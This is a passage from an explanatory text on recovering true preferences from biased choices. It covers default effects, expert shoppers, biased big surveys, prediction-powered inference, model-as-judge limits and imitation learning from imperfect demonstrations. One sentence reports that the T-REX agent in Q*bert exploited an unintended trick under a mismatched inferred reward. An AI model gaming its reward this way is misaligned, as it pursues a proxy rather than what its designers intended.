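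| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| No more likely to prefer enrolment than consistent employees | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
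| Less at stake in the decision than consistent employees | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The last row comes from a model in which people go against the default only if they care enough about the result to make the effort. Within each group of similar employees, the model attributes all the variation in consistency to how much each person stands to gain. The row above it is based on the assumption that consistency is unrelated to preferences among similar employees. The estimate for people who follow the default differs by 15 percentage points between the two rows, and the enrolment figures fit both.

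Goldin and Reck could partly test whether the less biased employees had different preferences from the rest. Groups with a larger share of consistent employees were much keener on the plan, which would not be expected if consistency were unrelated to preferences. Employees who earned more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those who earned less than $20,000, after adjusting for age, race and sex. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. A learner that applied the figure of 77.7% to everyone would probably overestimate how many people wanted to enrol.

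This test compares groups, so it can't show whether the same relationship holds among people with the same pay, age, race and sex. Goldin and Reck think it would be odd for the relationship to be exactly reversed within groups. That gives them a reason to lower the estimate, but they can't work out precisely by how much.

### A bias that affects the trusted group too

The consistent employees may also be biased. Most consistent employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000 chose not to enrol. They may have given too little weight to retirement, in which case they would have stayed out under both rules and the method would mistake their bias for a preference. Or they may have expected to leave within two years, too soon to keep the 50 cents the company added to each dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of salary.

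Goldin and Reck compared these explanations by looking at how many people in each group were still at the company after two years. Groups whose members tended to stay had a stronger preference for enrolment, and differences in staying accounted for over 90% of the variation between groups. This fits the idea that employees were responding sensibly to their prospects, but it doesn't rule out bias, since people who care too little about the future might also change jobs more often.

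The same problem would arise in the running example if an app preselected the café for half of the noon orders and the doughnut shop for the rest. People who made the same choice either way would have ignored the preselection, but they would still be hungry and able to smell the doughnuts. The method would therefore remove the effect of the default but not the effect of temptation.

### Shoppers who know the product

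Another way to find less biased people is to look for experts. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) asked why shoppers pay more for national brands when a shop's own brand is available. They used household purchase records and a survey from the market research company Nielsen. They concentrated on products that are physically the same across brands, so a preference for the national brand is a plausible sign of a mistake.

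For headache remedies, Bronnenberg and colleagues found that the average consumer chose the national brand 26% of the time and pharmacists 9%. If we treat pharmacists' purchases as unbiased and assume that everyone wants the same thing from a headache pill, we can make the same calculation as for the café. The average consumer's odds of choosing the store brand are 2.8 and a pharmacist's are 10.1, so whatever pharmacists know that others don't multiplies the odds by about 3.6.

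This factor would not transfer well to most other products. The researchers extended their analysis to 50 categories of health products and 241 of food and drink. Their results suggest that misinformation and related mistakes explain a sizeable share of the extra money people pay for national brands of health products, but a much smaller share for most food and drink. Suppose shoppers choose a national brand of cola 60% of the time. Applying the factor from headache remedies would cut this to 30%, and most of that reduction would probably be wrong, because many people can taste the difference and prefer the national brand.

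Even within one kind of product, the comparison may partly reflect differences in taste. Pharmacists probably differ from the average shopper in income and education as well as knowledge. Some people may also find a familiar packet reassuring, and a learner that treated this as a mistake would be making a normative assumption. For pantry staples such as salt and sugar, the study partly addresses this problem by comparing chefs with non-chefs of similar demographic background. National brands' share of purchases was 12 percentage points lower among the chefs. This makes income a less likely explanation, but people who choose to become chefs may still care about different things when they shop.

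### Extrapolating to a person without the bias

A designer who has no group of experts can measure how biased each person is and extrapolate to someone with no bias. Suppose a survey scores self-control from 0 to 1. People who score 0.2 buy 4.2 doughnuts a week on average, and people who score 0.8 buy 1.8. If purchases fall linearly as the score rises, a person with a perfect score would buy one a week. The learner would conclude that someone who scores 0.2 and buys 4.2 doughnuts wants only one. Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky used this approach to predict how many sugary drinks people would buy with better nutrition knowledge and self-control.

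The conclusion is right only if self-control is unrelated to how much people like doughnuts. People who don't care for sweets may report good self-control because they are rarely tempted. If taste accounted for half of the difference in purchases, the person who buys 4.2 doughnuts would want 2.6, and a system that aimed for one would deprive them of doughnuts they would be glad to have eaten. The extrapolation also goes beyond the data, since few people are likely to have a perfect score, and the line may not stay straight.

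### Separating bias from taste

The same error could occur in the running example if the designer had no reflective choices from the person and instead used those of colleagues who are rarely tempted. Suppose the colleagues pick the café 90% of the time because they like it more than the person does. Comparing their 90% with the person's 30% gives a correction factor of 21 instead of 7. The learner would then estimate the person's café share as 90% instead of 75%, and their swimming share as 95% instead of 85%.

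Using the person's own choices avoids this problem only if the trusted occasions resemble the others. Suppose, contrary to the stipulation in the running example, that the person wants lighter food on days when they plan to exercise. On reflection, they would pick the café 90% of the time on those days and 60% of the time on others. If half of their advance orders are for exercise days, the trusted set will show a café share of 75%. But if they exercise on only one day in ten, their reflective share over all days is

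$$0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.9 \times 0.60 = 0.63$$

So 12 of the 45 percentage points that the learner attributes to temptation would really come from wanting different food on different days. A learner with the person's calendar could correct this error by comparing exercise days with other exercise days, as Goldin and Reck compared employees with similar pay. Without the calendar, it could not detect the error.

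A designer can prevent this kind of selection by choosing at random which days to ask about. A person who orders ahead whenever they feel like it may do so on unusual days. But if an app asks them after dinner on randomly chosen evenings, and they nearly always answer, exercise days will appear in the trusted set about as often as they occur in the person's life.

Selection between people is harder to remove because a designer can't randomly assign self-control. Goldin and Reck suggest randomly changing something that makes people more or less susceptible to the bias but doesn't affect what they want. They illustrate this with invented figures for customers deciding whether a company may use their data.

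| | Ordinary conditions | Conditions that make careful choice easier |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it when they have to opt in | 40% | 45% |
| Allow it when they have to opt out | 65% | 50% |
| Consistent customers | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent customers who prefer to allow it | 53% | 47% |

The easier conditions make another 20% of customers consistent. The proportion of all customers who consistently allow the company to use their data rises by only 5 percentage points, so a quarter of the newly consistent customers prefer to allow it. A learner that assumed they were like the customers who were already consistent would have estimated 53%.

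This directly tests whether less biased people want different things, but only among people whose behaviour the change affects. The remaining 5% of customers follow the default in both conditions, and their preferences could differ from those of the other customers. The change must also not alter preferences. For the pension plan, Goldin and Reck suggest either a simpler enrolment process or financial counselling. The simpler process seems safer, since a counsellor might change what employees want. The company's records contained no such change, so the researchers could not run this test on its employees.

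### Checking the transfer assumption

Random selection and better comparisons improve the measurement of a bias in one task, but they don't show that the bias is the same in another. To check that, the designer needs trusted choices in the second task too. In the swimming example, a factor of 7 predicts that the person would choose to swim 85% of the time on reflection, and a factor of 3 predicts 71%. Even if the learner knew the factor at lunch exactly, it would need about 60 trusted choices about evenings to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With 60 such choices, it could estimate the person's preference about evenings directly, without the correction.

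The check is more useful when the designer wants to correct many tasks. Trusted choices in three or four tasks, picked at random from a list of fifty, would give some idea of how much the factor varies. If the factor were near 7 in all of them, the designer could reasonably apply it to the rest. If it were 7 for lunch, 2 for television and 1 for travel, the learner should widen its range for the factor in every other task, and many of those ranges would then be too wide to show which option the person prefers.

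## How much a few unbiased choices are worth beside many biased ones

Without a trusted correction for the bias, a learner can still average the biased choices with unbiased ones from the same task. Pooling all 1,000 meals in the running example misled the learner because every meal counted equally. Weighting the two kinds of choice differently works better, and the best weights show how many unbiased choices a biased sample can replace.

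### The exchange rate

Suppose the learner wants to know how often the person would pick the café on reflection. It has $n$ unbiased choices, each with variance $s^2$, so their average has variance $s^2/n$. It also has so many biased choices that chance no longer affects their average, which is wrong by $b$. If the biased average gets weight $w$ and the unbiased average gets the rest, the expected squared error is

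$$w^2b^2 + (1-w)^2\,\frac{s^2}{n}$$

This is smallest when $w = s^2/(s^2+nb^2)$, and it then equals

$$\frac{s^2}{\,n + s^2/b^2\,}$$

The unbiased choices alone would give $s^2/n$. Adding an unlimited biased sample therefore has the same effect as adding $s^2/b^2$ unbiased choices.

In the running example, $s^2$ is $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$ and $b$ is 0.45, so an unlimited number of tempted choices is worth 0.93 of one reflective choice. With 50 reflective choices, the tempted ones should get a weight of about 2%, and including them reduces the typical error only from 6.12 percentage points to 6.07.

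If temptation lowered the café's share by 5 points instead of 45, the unlimited sample would be worth 75 reflective choices. Giving it the best weight, 60%, would reduce the typical error to 3.9 points. The 950 tempted choices in the record would already be worth 69, so collecting more would add little. As a rule of thumb, a very large biased sample is worth as much as the trusted set when its bias equals the trusted set's standard error, which is about 6 points for 50 choices.

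### When the size of the bias is unknown

The best weight depends on $b$, which the learner usually doesn't know. The learner can estimate $b$ as the biased average minus the trusted one, but subtracting that estimate from the biased average just gives the trusted average again. The estimate may help correct for bias in other tasks, but here it adds no information beyond the trusted choices.

The learner could instead use the estimated gap to set the weight. The table compares this method with knowing the bias and with guessing that it is 5 points. Errors are typical values in percentage points for 50 trusted choices and an unlimited biased sample, assuming the chance error is normally distributed. Ignoring the biased choices would give an error of 6.1 points in every row.

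| True bias | Bias known | Bias guessed to be 5 points | Bias estimated from the 50 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3.9 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 18 points | 5.8 | 11.1 | 6.8 |
| 45 points | 6.1 | 27.1 | 6.3 |

Assuming too little bias does far more damage than assuming too much. A designer who assumed a bias of 45 points when it was 5 would have a typical error of 6.0, which is no worse than ignoring the biased choices. Estimating the bias is fairly safe, but it gains only one point when the bias is small and makes the estimate slightly worse when the bias is moderate. With only 50 trusted choices, the learner can't reliably tell a harmless bias from a moderate one.

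### The big data paradox

A large biased sample also makes people too confident, because confidence intervals shrink around the wrong answer. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the *big data paradox*. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it by comparing three surveys that asked American adults whether they had had a Covid-19 vaccine with official counts of first doses.

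| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey came closest to the official figure, which fell within its 95% confidence intervals in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. The exchange rate gives a similar figure. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.25, so a sample with an error of 17 points is worth at most $0.25/0.17^2$, or about 8.7 random respondents, however large it is.

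Meng's formula shows how little selection is needed to do this. If $m$ people respond out of a population of $M$, the error is

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{M-m}{m}}\;\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. For 250,000 respondents out of 255 million adults, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of around 0.01 is enough to produce an error of 17 points, if we ignore the survey's weighting. Nobody would notice such a weak correlation in the responses themselves. Bradley and colleagues could calculate it only because they had the official count.

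Adjusting the samples did not remove the bias. The Facebook survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and its organisers didn't weight for education or race. The Census Bureau weighted its survey for both and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May.

Bias can mislead even a learner that only needs to compare options, because it may not be the same for all of them. In March 2021, the two large surveys' rankings of the states by vaccination rate hardly matched the official ranking, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.26. By May the correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, even though the surveys' overall errors had grown.

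The same thing happened in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents with one of 2,700. The larger survey overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average and the smaller one by 14. By the exchange rate, the larger survey was worth fewer than two random respondents and the smaller one at most 13. But being small doesn't make a survey accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the official figure.

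These surveys were biased mainly because of who answered, whereas the tempted diner's record is biased because of how one person chooses. The exchange rate between biased and unbiased data is the same in both cases, since it depends only on how far the average is from the truth.

### Biased and trusted labels for the same items

So far, the biased and unbiased choices have been about different meals. Suppose instead that on 50 randomly chosen evenings an app asks the person what they would like for lunch the next day, then lets them choose freely at noon. The learner has both an unbiased and a biased choice for those 50 days, and only a biased choice for another 950.

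Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method for data of this form. They had in mind scientists with a few reliable measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning program. The method averages the predictions over the large set, then corrects that average by the predictions' mean error on the items that someone has also measured. Tempted choices can take the place of the predictions. With an adjustable weight $\lambda$, the estimate is

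$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar F_N - \bar F_n)$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ is the average of the trusted labels, $\bar F_n$ is the average of the biased labels for the same items, and $\bar F_N$ is the average of the biased labels for all the other items. In the original method, $\lambda$ is 1.

Suppose the person chose the café on 39 of the 50 evenings (78%). At noon, they chose it on 17 of those 50 days (34%), but on only 30% of the other 950 days. Apparently, the person was by chance slightly keener on the café than usual on those 50 days. With $\lambda = 1$, the learner lowers its estimate from 78% to 74%.

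This correction is too large. Even if the person picked the café at noon only when they had picked it the evening before, the two choices would differ on 45% of days. The typical error with $\lambda = 1$ would be 7.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the trusted choices alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this problem by choosing $\lambda$ from the data. When the biased labels are uninformative, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the method ignores them. Here the best value is about 0.34, which gives an estimate of 76.6% and a typical error of 5.7 points. With enough data, the tuned method is never worse than using the trusted labels alone. This guarantee is less reliable when there are only a few trusted labels, because chance can affect the choice of $\lambda$.

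The value of the biased labels depends on their correlation $r$ with the trusted ones. With unlimited biased labels, the trusted set counts as up to

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

times its real size. That is 1.3 times at $r = 0.5$ and 5.3 times at $r = 0.9$, so 50 trusted labels would count as 67 or 263.

A large bias also limits how high the correlation can be. If the café gets 75% of the choices made on reflection and 30% of those made under temptation, the correlation can't exceed 0.38, and the 50 trusted choices would count as at most 58. If the café got 70% under temptation, the correlation could reach 0.88, and the 50 choices could count as 225.

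Unlike simple averaging, this method doesn't require the learner to know the size of the bias, and it needs no transfer assumption because it stays within one task. But the items with trusted labels must be a random sample of the items the learner wants to know about. Asking the questions could break this condition. If being asked in the evening raised the person's café share at noon from 30% to 40%, those 50 days would no longer resemble the others, and the original method would underestimate the reflective share by 10 points on average.

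*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises that when the biased labels come from a prediction program, the program must also be independent of the data used for the estimate. A program trained on the same 50 trusted choices might fit them almost perfectly and do much worse on the other 950. The learner would then underestimate the program's error and correct too little for it.

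### A limit of twice the data

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) examines how much this kind of correction can achieve when one language model judges another. Developers would like to use a model as a cheap judge and have experts check only a few of its verdicts. But the judge's errors can badly distort a comparison. Suppose it grades several models on yes-or-no questions, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, so the best model disagrees with the judge most often and gets the lowest score.

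Dorner and colleagues proved that when both kinds of label are yes-or-no, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference does at least as well as any other unbiased method that samples items at random and doesn't model how the labels depend on each item's content. The factor $1/(1-r^2)$ is therefore the most that any such method can gain.

They also proved that $r^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Each expert label then counts as at most two, however many verdicts the judge provides. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge rejects every wrong answer but also one in nine of the right ones. The judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time, as often as the model is right, so the limit applies, and each expert label counts as 1.8.

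Someone who assumed every answer was right would also agree with the experts 90% of the time. The limit therefore applies to cheap labels that match the trusted ones no more often than a constant guess would. The tempted choices meet this condition because they match the reflective choices on at most 55% of days, while always guessing "café" would match on 75%. Their actual ceiling is 1.17, well below two.

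High agreement doesn't guarantee that a learner will need fewer trusted choices either. If someone picked the café 95% of the time both in the evening and at noon, but the two choices were unrelated from day to day, they would still match on about 90% of days. The noon choices would be unbiased, but a learner that didn't know this would have to check them against the trusted evening choices, so it would need as many of those as it would without the noon choices.

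In tests on a general-knowledge exam and a chatbot comparison, Dorner and colleagues found that yes-or-no verdicts from a model could make each expert label count as more than two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models they used, such as GPT-4, are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on the model. If the judge makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$, so a judge with a tenth of the errors could make each expert label count as up to 20. Such a judge may be achievable where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

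The proof also covers human raters, whether their errors come from haste, poor instructions or a shared misconception. Designers who use a few expert judgements to correct many cheap ones should therefore expect the cheap ones to reduce the number of experts they need, but often by no more than half.

### When the untrusted data could be anything

Prediction-powered inference works only if the learner knows which labels are trusted. In the unlabelled version of the running example, the learner doesn't know this. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied the worst case, where a fraction $q$ of the data comes from the source of interest and the rest could be anything, including data invented to mislead the learner.

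If $q$ is one half, the bad data could be an exact copy of the good data shifted to a different place. The data would then form two identical clusters, with no way to tell which was real. If $q$ is 5%, there could be 20 such clusters. Charikar and colleagues therefore use *list-decodable learning*, which allows the learner to return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be nearly right. This works because bad data that resemble the good data can't move the answer far, and bad data that differ greatly form a separate cluster, which adds another answer to the list.

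In *semi-verified learning*, the learner also has a few data points that someone has checked. The number of checked points needed to choose from a list of $m$ candidates grows only with $\log m$. For example, if each point ruled out half of the remaining candidates, five points would be enough for a list of 20.

Neither approach helps much with single choices between two restaurants. About 320 of the 1,000 meals were at the café, and these could include all 50 of the reflective ones or none of them. The list would have to include every café share from 0% to 100%, so choosing among them would depend entirely on the checked points. Both approaches need data with more structure, such as several judgements from each source.

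Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, calculated how much more. In their example, a company has a large set of product ratings and wants to know what students like, but it didn't record which customers were students. Each customer rated $k$ random products as good or bad, and each student's rating departs from the students' shared view with probability $\eta$. The company can recover nearly all of that view by asking students about a fixed number of products, provided the proportion of students in the original data satisfies

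$$q > \frac{1}{(2-2\eta)^k}$$

The number of products the learner has to ask about doesn't grow with the size of the catalogue. If students' ratings always match the shared view and each customer rated ten products, the threshold is one student in 1,024 customers. At or below the threshold, the other customers' ratings could completely hide the students'. For example, if each customer gave one rating and half the customers were students, the other half could give the opposite ratings, leaving every product with equal numbers of good and bad ratings.

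With $q$ at 5%, each customer would have to rate at least five products, or eight if $\eta$, the rate at which the reflective diner picks the doughnut shop, were 25%. The method also needs roughly as many customers as the number of products raised to the power $k$. For 100 products and five ratings each, that is about ten billion people, so the method works in principle but is impractical.

### Questioning a crowd that is mostly wrong

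A learner that can choose its own questions needs much less data. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) considers learning from a crowd of raters, most of whom may be wrong, and a trusted expert who is expensive to consult. For example, the crowd might have 100 raters who all answer the same yes-or-no questions, and five of them are never wrong.

If more than 95 raters agree, at least one reliable rater is among them, so their answer must be right. If 95 or fewer agree, the learner asks the expert and dismisses everyone who was wrong. This removes at least five people, because either the majority was wrong or everyone outside it was. The learner then repeats the process with the remaining raters, accepting an answer only if fewer than five disagree. After at most 19 questions to the expert, only the reliable raters are left.

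Zeng and Shen extend this to reliable raters who sometimes make mistakes, but their guarantee requires an error rate below one sixteenth of the proportion of reliable raters. If 5% of raters are reliable, that limit is about 0.3%. Choices like the reflective diner's are too noisy for such a method.

### More accurate lists

Until recently, even the best answer on the list could be fairly inaccurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a learner can make the error as small as it likes by accepting a longer list. They assume that the good data follow a bell-shaped distribution with a known spread and that the learner wants to find its centre. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the centre, measured in standard deviations, the list needs about

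$$L = \exp\!\left(C\,\frac{\log^2(1/q)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

candidates, where $C$ is a constant. They also proved that no method can manage with a substantially shorter list. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, meaning the number of separate quantities the learner is estimating.

About $\log L/\varepsilon^2$ trusted points are then enough to pick out a good candidate. If all the constants were 1, a learner with 5% good data would need about 144 trusted points to reach an error of half a standard deviation. With trusted points alone, the same accuracy would take about 4,000 points for 1,000 quantities but only four for a single quantity, so the method is useful only when there are many quantities to estimate.

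The efficient version of the method needs a number of untrusted points that grows exponentially with $L$. With the same constants and a good fraction of 5%, $L$ would be about four thousand trillion, so nobody could collect enough data. Chen and colleagues describe the data requirement as manageable when the good fraction and the target error are fixed, because it then grows only moderately with the number of dimensions.

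### When the majority shares one bias

These worst-case results allow the bad data to mislead the learner in any way. Real choices are more likely to share a particular bias, such as a weakness for doughnuts. A shared bias makes some methods less reliable and others more reliable.

A shared bias makes combining sources less useful. Suppose the learner has 20 large samples, each with an error of about 10 points. In the running example, each sample alone would be worth 19 reflective choices. Together they would be worth 375 if their errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, but still only 19 if their errors were all the same. Errors in surveys seem to be partly shared. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for adults under 60. Of the 29 surveys that differed significantly from the official figure, 24 were too high.

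Voting suffers for the same reason. Zeng and Shen cite an experiment in which more than 60% of people confidently said that the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia, when it is Harrisburg. A single answer from an expert would identify everyone who shared that mistake, but it would take more questions to find people who made different mistakes.

The unlabelled record can also shorten the list of candidates. Suppose it includes the time of each order, and the orders fall into two groups, one with a café share of 30% and the other with 75%. The learner still doesn't know which group reflects the person's values, but it has two candidates instead of 20. With ten trusted choices, it would pick the right one at least 92% of the time, although those choices alone would give only a rough estimate of the share.

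This works only if some of the untrusted choices are unbiased. In the labelled version of the running example, the designer has already removed the reflective choices, and the remaining 950 were all made under temptation. Dividing them by time might produce one group with a café share of 25% and another with 45%, and a learner forced to choose between them would pick 45%. If the person picked the café in eight or more of ten trusted choices, though, the learner should doubt both candidates, because that would happen less than 3% of the time with a true share of 45%.

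## Weighting and ranking imperfect demonstrations

Robotics researchers face a similar problem when they have a few expert demonstrations and many poor ones. Most of their methods are forms of *imitation learning*, in which a program copies behaviour, often without working out what the demonstrator values. They have mainly tested these methods on demonstrations that were noisy or came from half-trained programs. Those tests don't show whether a method can handle a bias that nearly all the demonstrations share.

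### Confidence scores

It is often easier to recognise good behaviour than to produce it. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, give the example of basketball fans, who can judge play they couldn't match. In their method, someone gives some of the recorded actions a *confidence score* $r$, the probability that the action came from an optimal demonstrator. If optimal demonstrators produced a fraction $q$ of the record, Bayes' rule gives the frequency of each action $x$ among their demonstrations:

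$$P(x \mid \text{optimal}) = \frac{r(x)\,P(x)}{q}$$

The learner can therefore imitate the whole record and give each action a weight of $r/q$.

In the unlabelled version of the running example, $q$ is 5%. A café meal should get a score of about 12% and a doughnut meal about 2%. Although both scores are low, weighting by them raises the café's share of the record from 32.25% to the reflective share of 75%. However, a labeller could give exactly these scores only by already knowing the reflective share, which is what the learner is trying to find. A labeller who shared the person's weakness and swapped the two scores would reduce the café's share to 7%.

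Wu and colleagues' first method trains a classifier to predict scores for the unscored actions, then imitates the record with each action weighted by its score. Their second method uses no classifier and adjusts the imitating program until the program's behaviour, mixed with the non-optimal behaviour in the right proportion, matches the whole record.

Both methods were tested on simulated robots. The demonstrations came in equal parts from an optimal program and two half-trained ones, and 20% of the actions had scores. Both methods did much better than imitation without the scores, and the second learned nearly optimal behaviour in four tasks. Using only the scored actions, even with the right weights, worked less well, so the unscored actions helped.

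Wu and colleagues simulated the human labellers who would give these scores, using a classifier they had already trained on the demonstrations. In one task they also added random errors to the scores, and both methods still performed well. But those errors were as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so the result may not hold for a labeller who consistently favours doughnuts.

### Weighting with a few expert demonstrations

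If the learner knows which demonstrations came from an expert, nobody has to score the others. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, train a classifier to distinguish a small set of expert demonstrations from a large unlabelled set. A simple classifier would learn to score every expert action 1 and every other action 0, even though some of the others may be just as good. The researchers correct for this by estimating what proportion of the unlabelled actions are good. The classifier also uses the probability that the imitating program would choose each action, so the classifier and the program can improve together.

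An unlabelled action with score $d$ then gets a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1-d}$$

An action scored 0.9 has a weight of 10, nine times the weight of an action scored 0.1. Xu and colleagues report that their method, DWBC, earned more reward and trained faster than the earlier methods they compared it with.

An alternative, DemoDICE, calculates how often a good policy would take each action in each situation and divides this by how often the action appears in the data. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) compares DWBC and DemoDICE with a third method, WBCU, which calculates weights from a simpler classifier. The extra demonstrations came from a noisy expert in one kind of task and from an agent's whole training history in the other. DWBC and DemoDICE each did well on only one kind, while WBCU did well on both. So even without a shared bias, a method that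 handles one kind of poor demonstration may fail on another.

According to *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), these classifiers become unreliable when expert data are heavily outnumbered. In the running example, a classifier that called every choice untrusted would be right 95% of the time. The paper adds a term to the classifiers' training to reduce this problem.

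When all the extra demonstrations fall short of expert standard, a classifier that detects expert-like behaviour gives them all small weights, so the learner makes little use of even the fairly good ones. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) instead proposes giving an action more weight if it improves on what the learner would do.

Designers can also label bad examples. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) trains a learner on expert, undesirable and unlabelled demonstrations. For comparison, it also adapts DWBC to use all three, by training a second classifier to recognise undesirable behaviour and subtracting its score from the original classifier's. In the running example, a designer could mark some doughnut meals as mistakes. This would give the learner information about situations with no expert demonstrations, but calling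 those meals mistakes is a normative assumption.

### When a whole context is biased

Suppose the trusted set contains 50 reflective choices about office lunches but none about meals while travelling. The person usually faces temptation in both places. At the office, the person picks the café in 30% of tempted choices and 75% of reflective ones. An accurate classifier would give café meals a weight of $0.75/0.30 = 2.5$ and doughnut meals a weight of $0.25/0.70 \approx 0.36$. Applying these weights to the tempted choices gives a café share of 75%, but the learner could have read that directly from the trusted set, so the large record of tempted choices adds nothing here. A large record of imperfect demonstrations is more useful to a robot, which may have to act in many positions that the expert demonstrations don't cover.

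For meals while travelling, the result depends on what the classifier assumes.

| Café's share of recorded travel meals | How the learner weights them | Café share it copies |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Equally, because it has no trusted examples | 30% |
| 30% | As it weights office lunches | 75% |
| 0% | With any positive weights | 0% |

In the first row, the weights may all be very small, but only their relative sizes affect the copied share. The second row relies on the transfer assumption and would be wrong if the person really preferred doughnuts while travelling. In the third row, the person always gave in to temptation, so the record contains no café meals. No weighting rule can help there, because it can only change how much each recorded choice counts.

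### Learning from rankings

A learner that infers a reward function can recommend behaviour better than any it has observed. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, do this with a method called T-REX, which learns from a ranking of demonstrations. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward in demonstration $\tau$, the model assumes that $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$ with probability

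$$\frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)}+e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

This is the noisy-rational model with $\alpha = 1$, applied to whole demonstrations. A neural network learns the rewards that make the given ranking most probable, and a second program then learns to maximise those rewards. The network usually trains on short clips, so a few demonstrations can supply thousands of pairs to compare.

Suppose three robots run 1, 2 and 3 metres, and someone ranks the longer runs higher. A program that copied the best robot would run 3 metres. A reward that rises with distance fits the ranking, and a program that maximised it would try to run further.

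Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. The demonstrations came from programs at different stages of training. With T-REX, two of the robots went further than the best demonstration, even when T-REX learned from only the nine worst. The third did worse than the best demonstration in one of two tests.

They also tried eight Atari games, with 12 ranked demonstrations for each.

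| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Better of two imitation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, but each score is the best average from three training runs, so a typical run would probably do less well. A high score also doesn't mean that T-REX inferred the right reward. In Q*bert, the program repeatedly made an enemy jump off the edge, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained, and the inferred reward didn't match the true one well. In Pong, the inferred reward favoured long, close games.

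The rankings in the table came from the true game scores. When Brown and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare videos of the same demonstrations instead, the resulting rankings were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In one robot task, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. The researchers made these errors by randomly swapping neighbours in the ranking, so the errors had no consistent direction.

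T-REX also worked fairly well when the researchers ranked the robot demonstrations by date, assuming that a program improves as it trains. This would be a bad assumption for someone forming a habit. If a person's phone use rises every month because of poor self-control, ranking the months by date would teach the learner that the person prefers to use the phone more.

### Rankings from biased people

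Comparisons are most useful when people can judge an action better than they can perform it. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, attributes poor robot demonstrations to the difficulty of remote control, the number of ways a robot can move, and people's cognitive limitations. Someone comparing two videos doesn't have to operate the robot, which removes the first two problems, though cognitive limitations can still affect the comparison. Each comparison provides little information, so Bıyık develops ways to choose the most informative questions.

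Suppose the diner compares two past weeks that differ in only one meal, eaten at the café in one week and the doughnut shop in the other. They prefer the week with the extra café meal 75% of the time when asked after dinner on Sunday, but 30% of the time when asked while standing hungry outside the doughnut shop. With enough of the Sunday comparisons, T-REX would infer that the café's reward is 1.10 higher, and a system that maximised this reward would always choose the café. With enough of the comparisons made outside the doughnut shop, it would infer that the doughnut shop's reward is 0.85 higher, and the system would never choose the café. Copying the diner's tempted choices would be better than this, because 30% of them were at the café.

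A majority vote would not help if the raters shared the bias. Brown and colleagues collected six labels for each pair and used the most common one. Excluding ties, the majority of six independent raters is right for 96% of pairs if each rater is right 75% of the time, but for only 9% if each is right 30% of the time.

Even an accurate ranking can hide a shared bias. If the only wrong comparisons are the 15% about lunch, the ranking is 85% correct overall, but the learner still gets the person's lunch preferences backwards.

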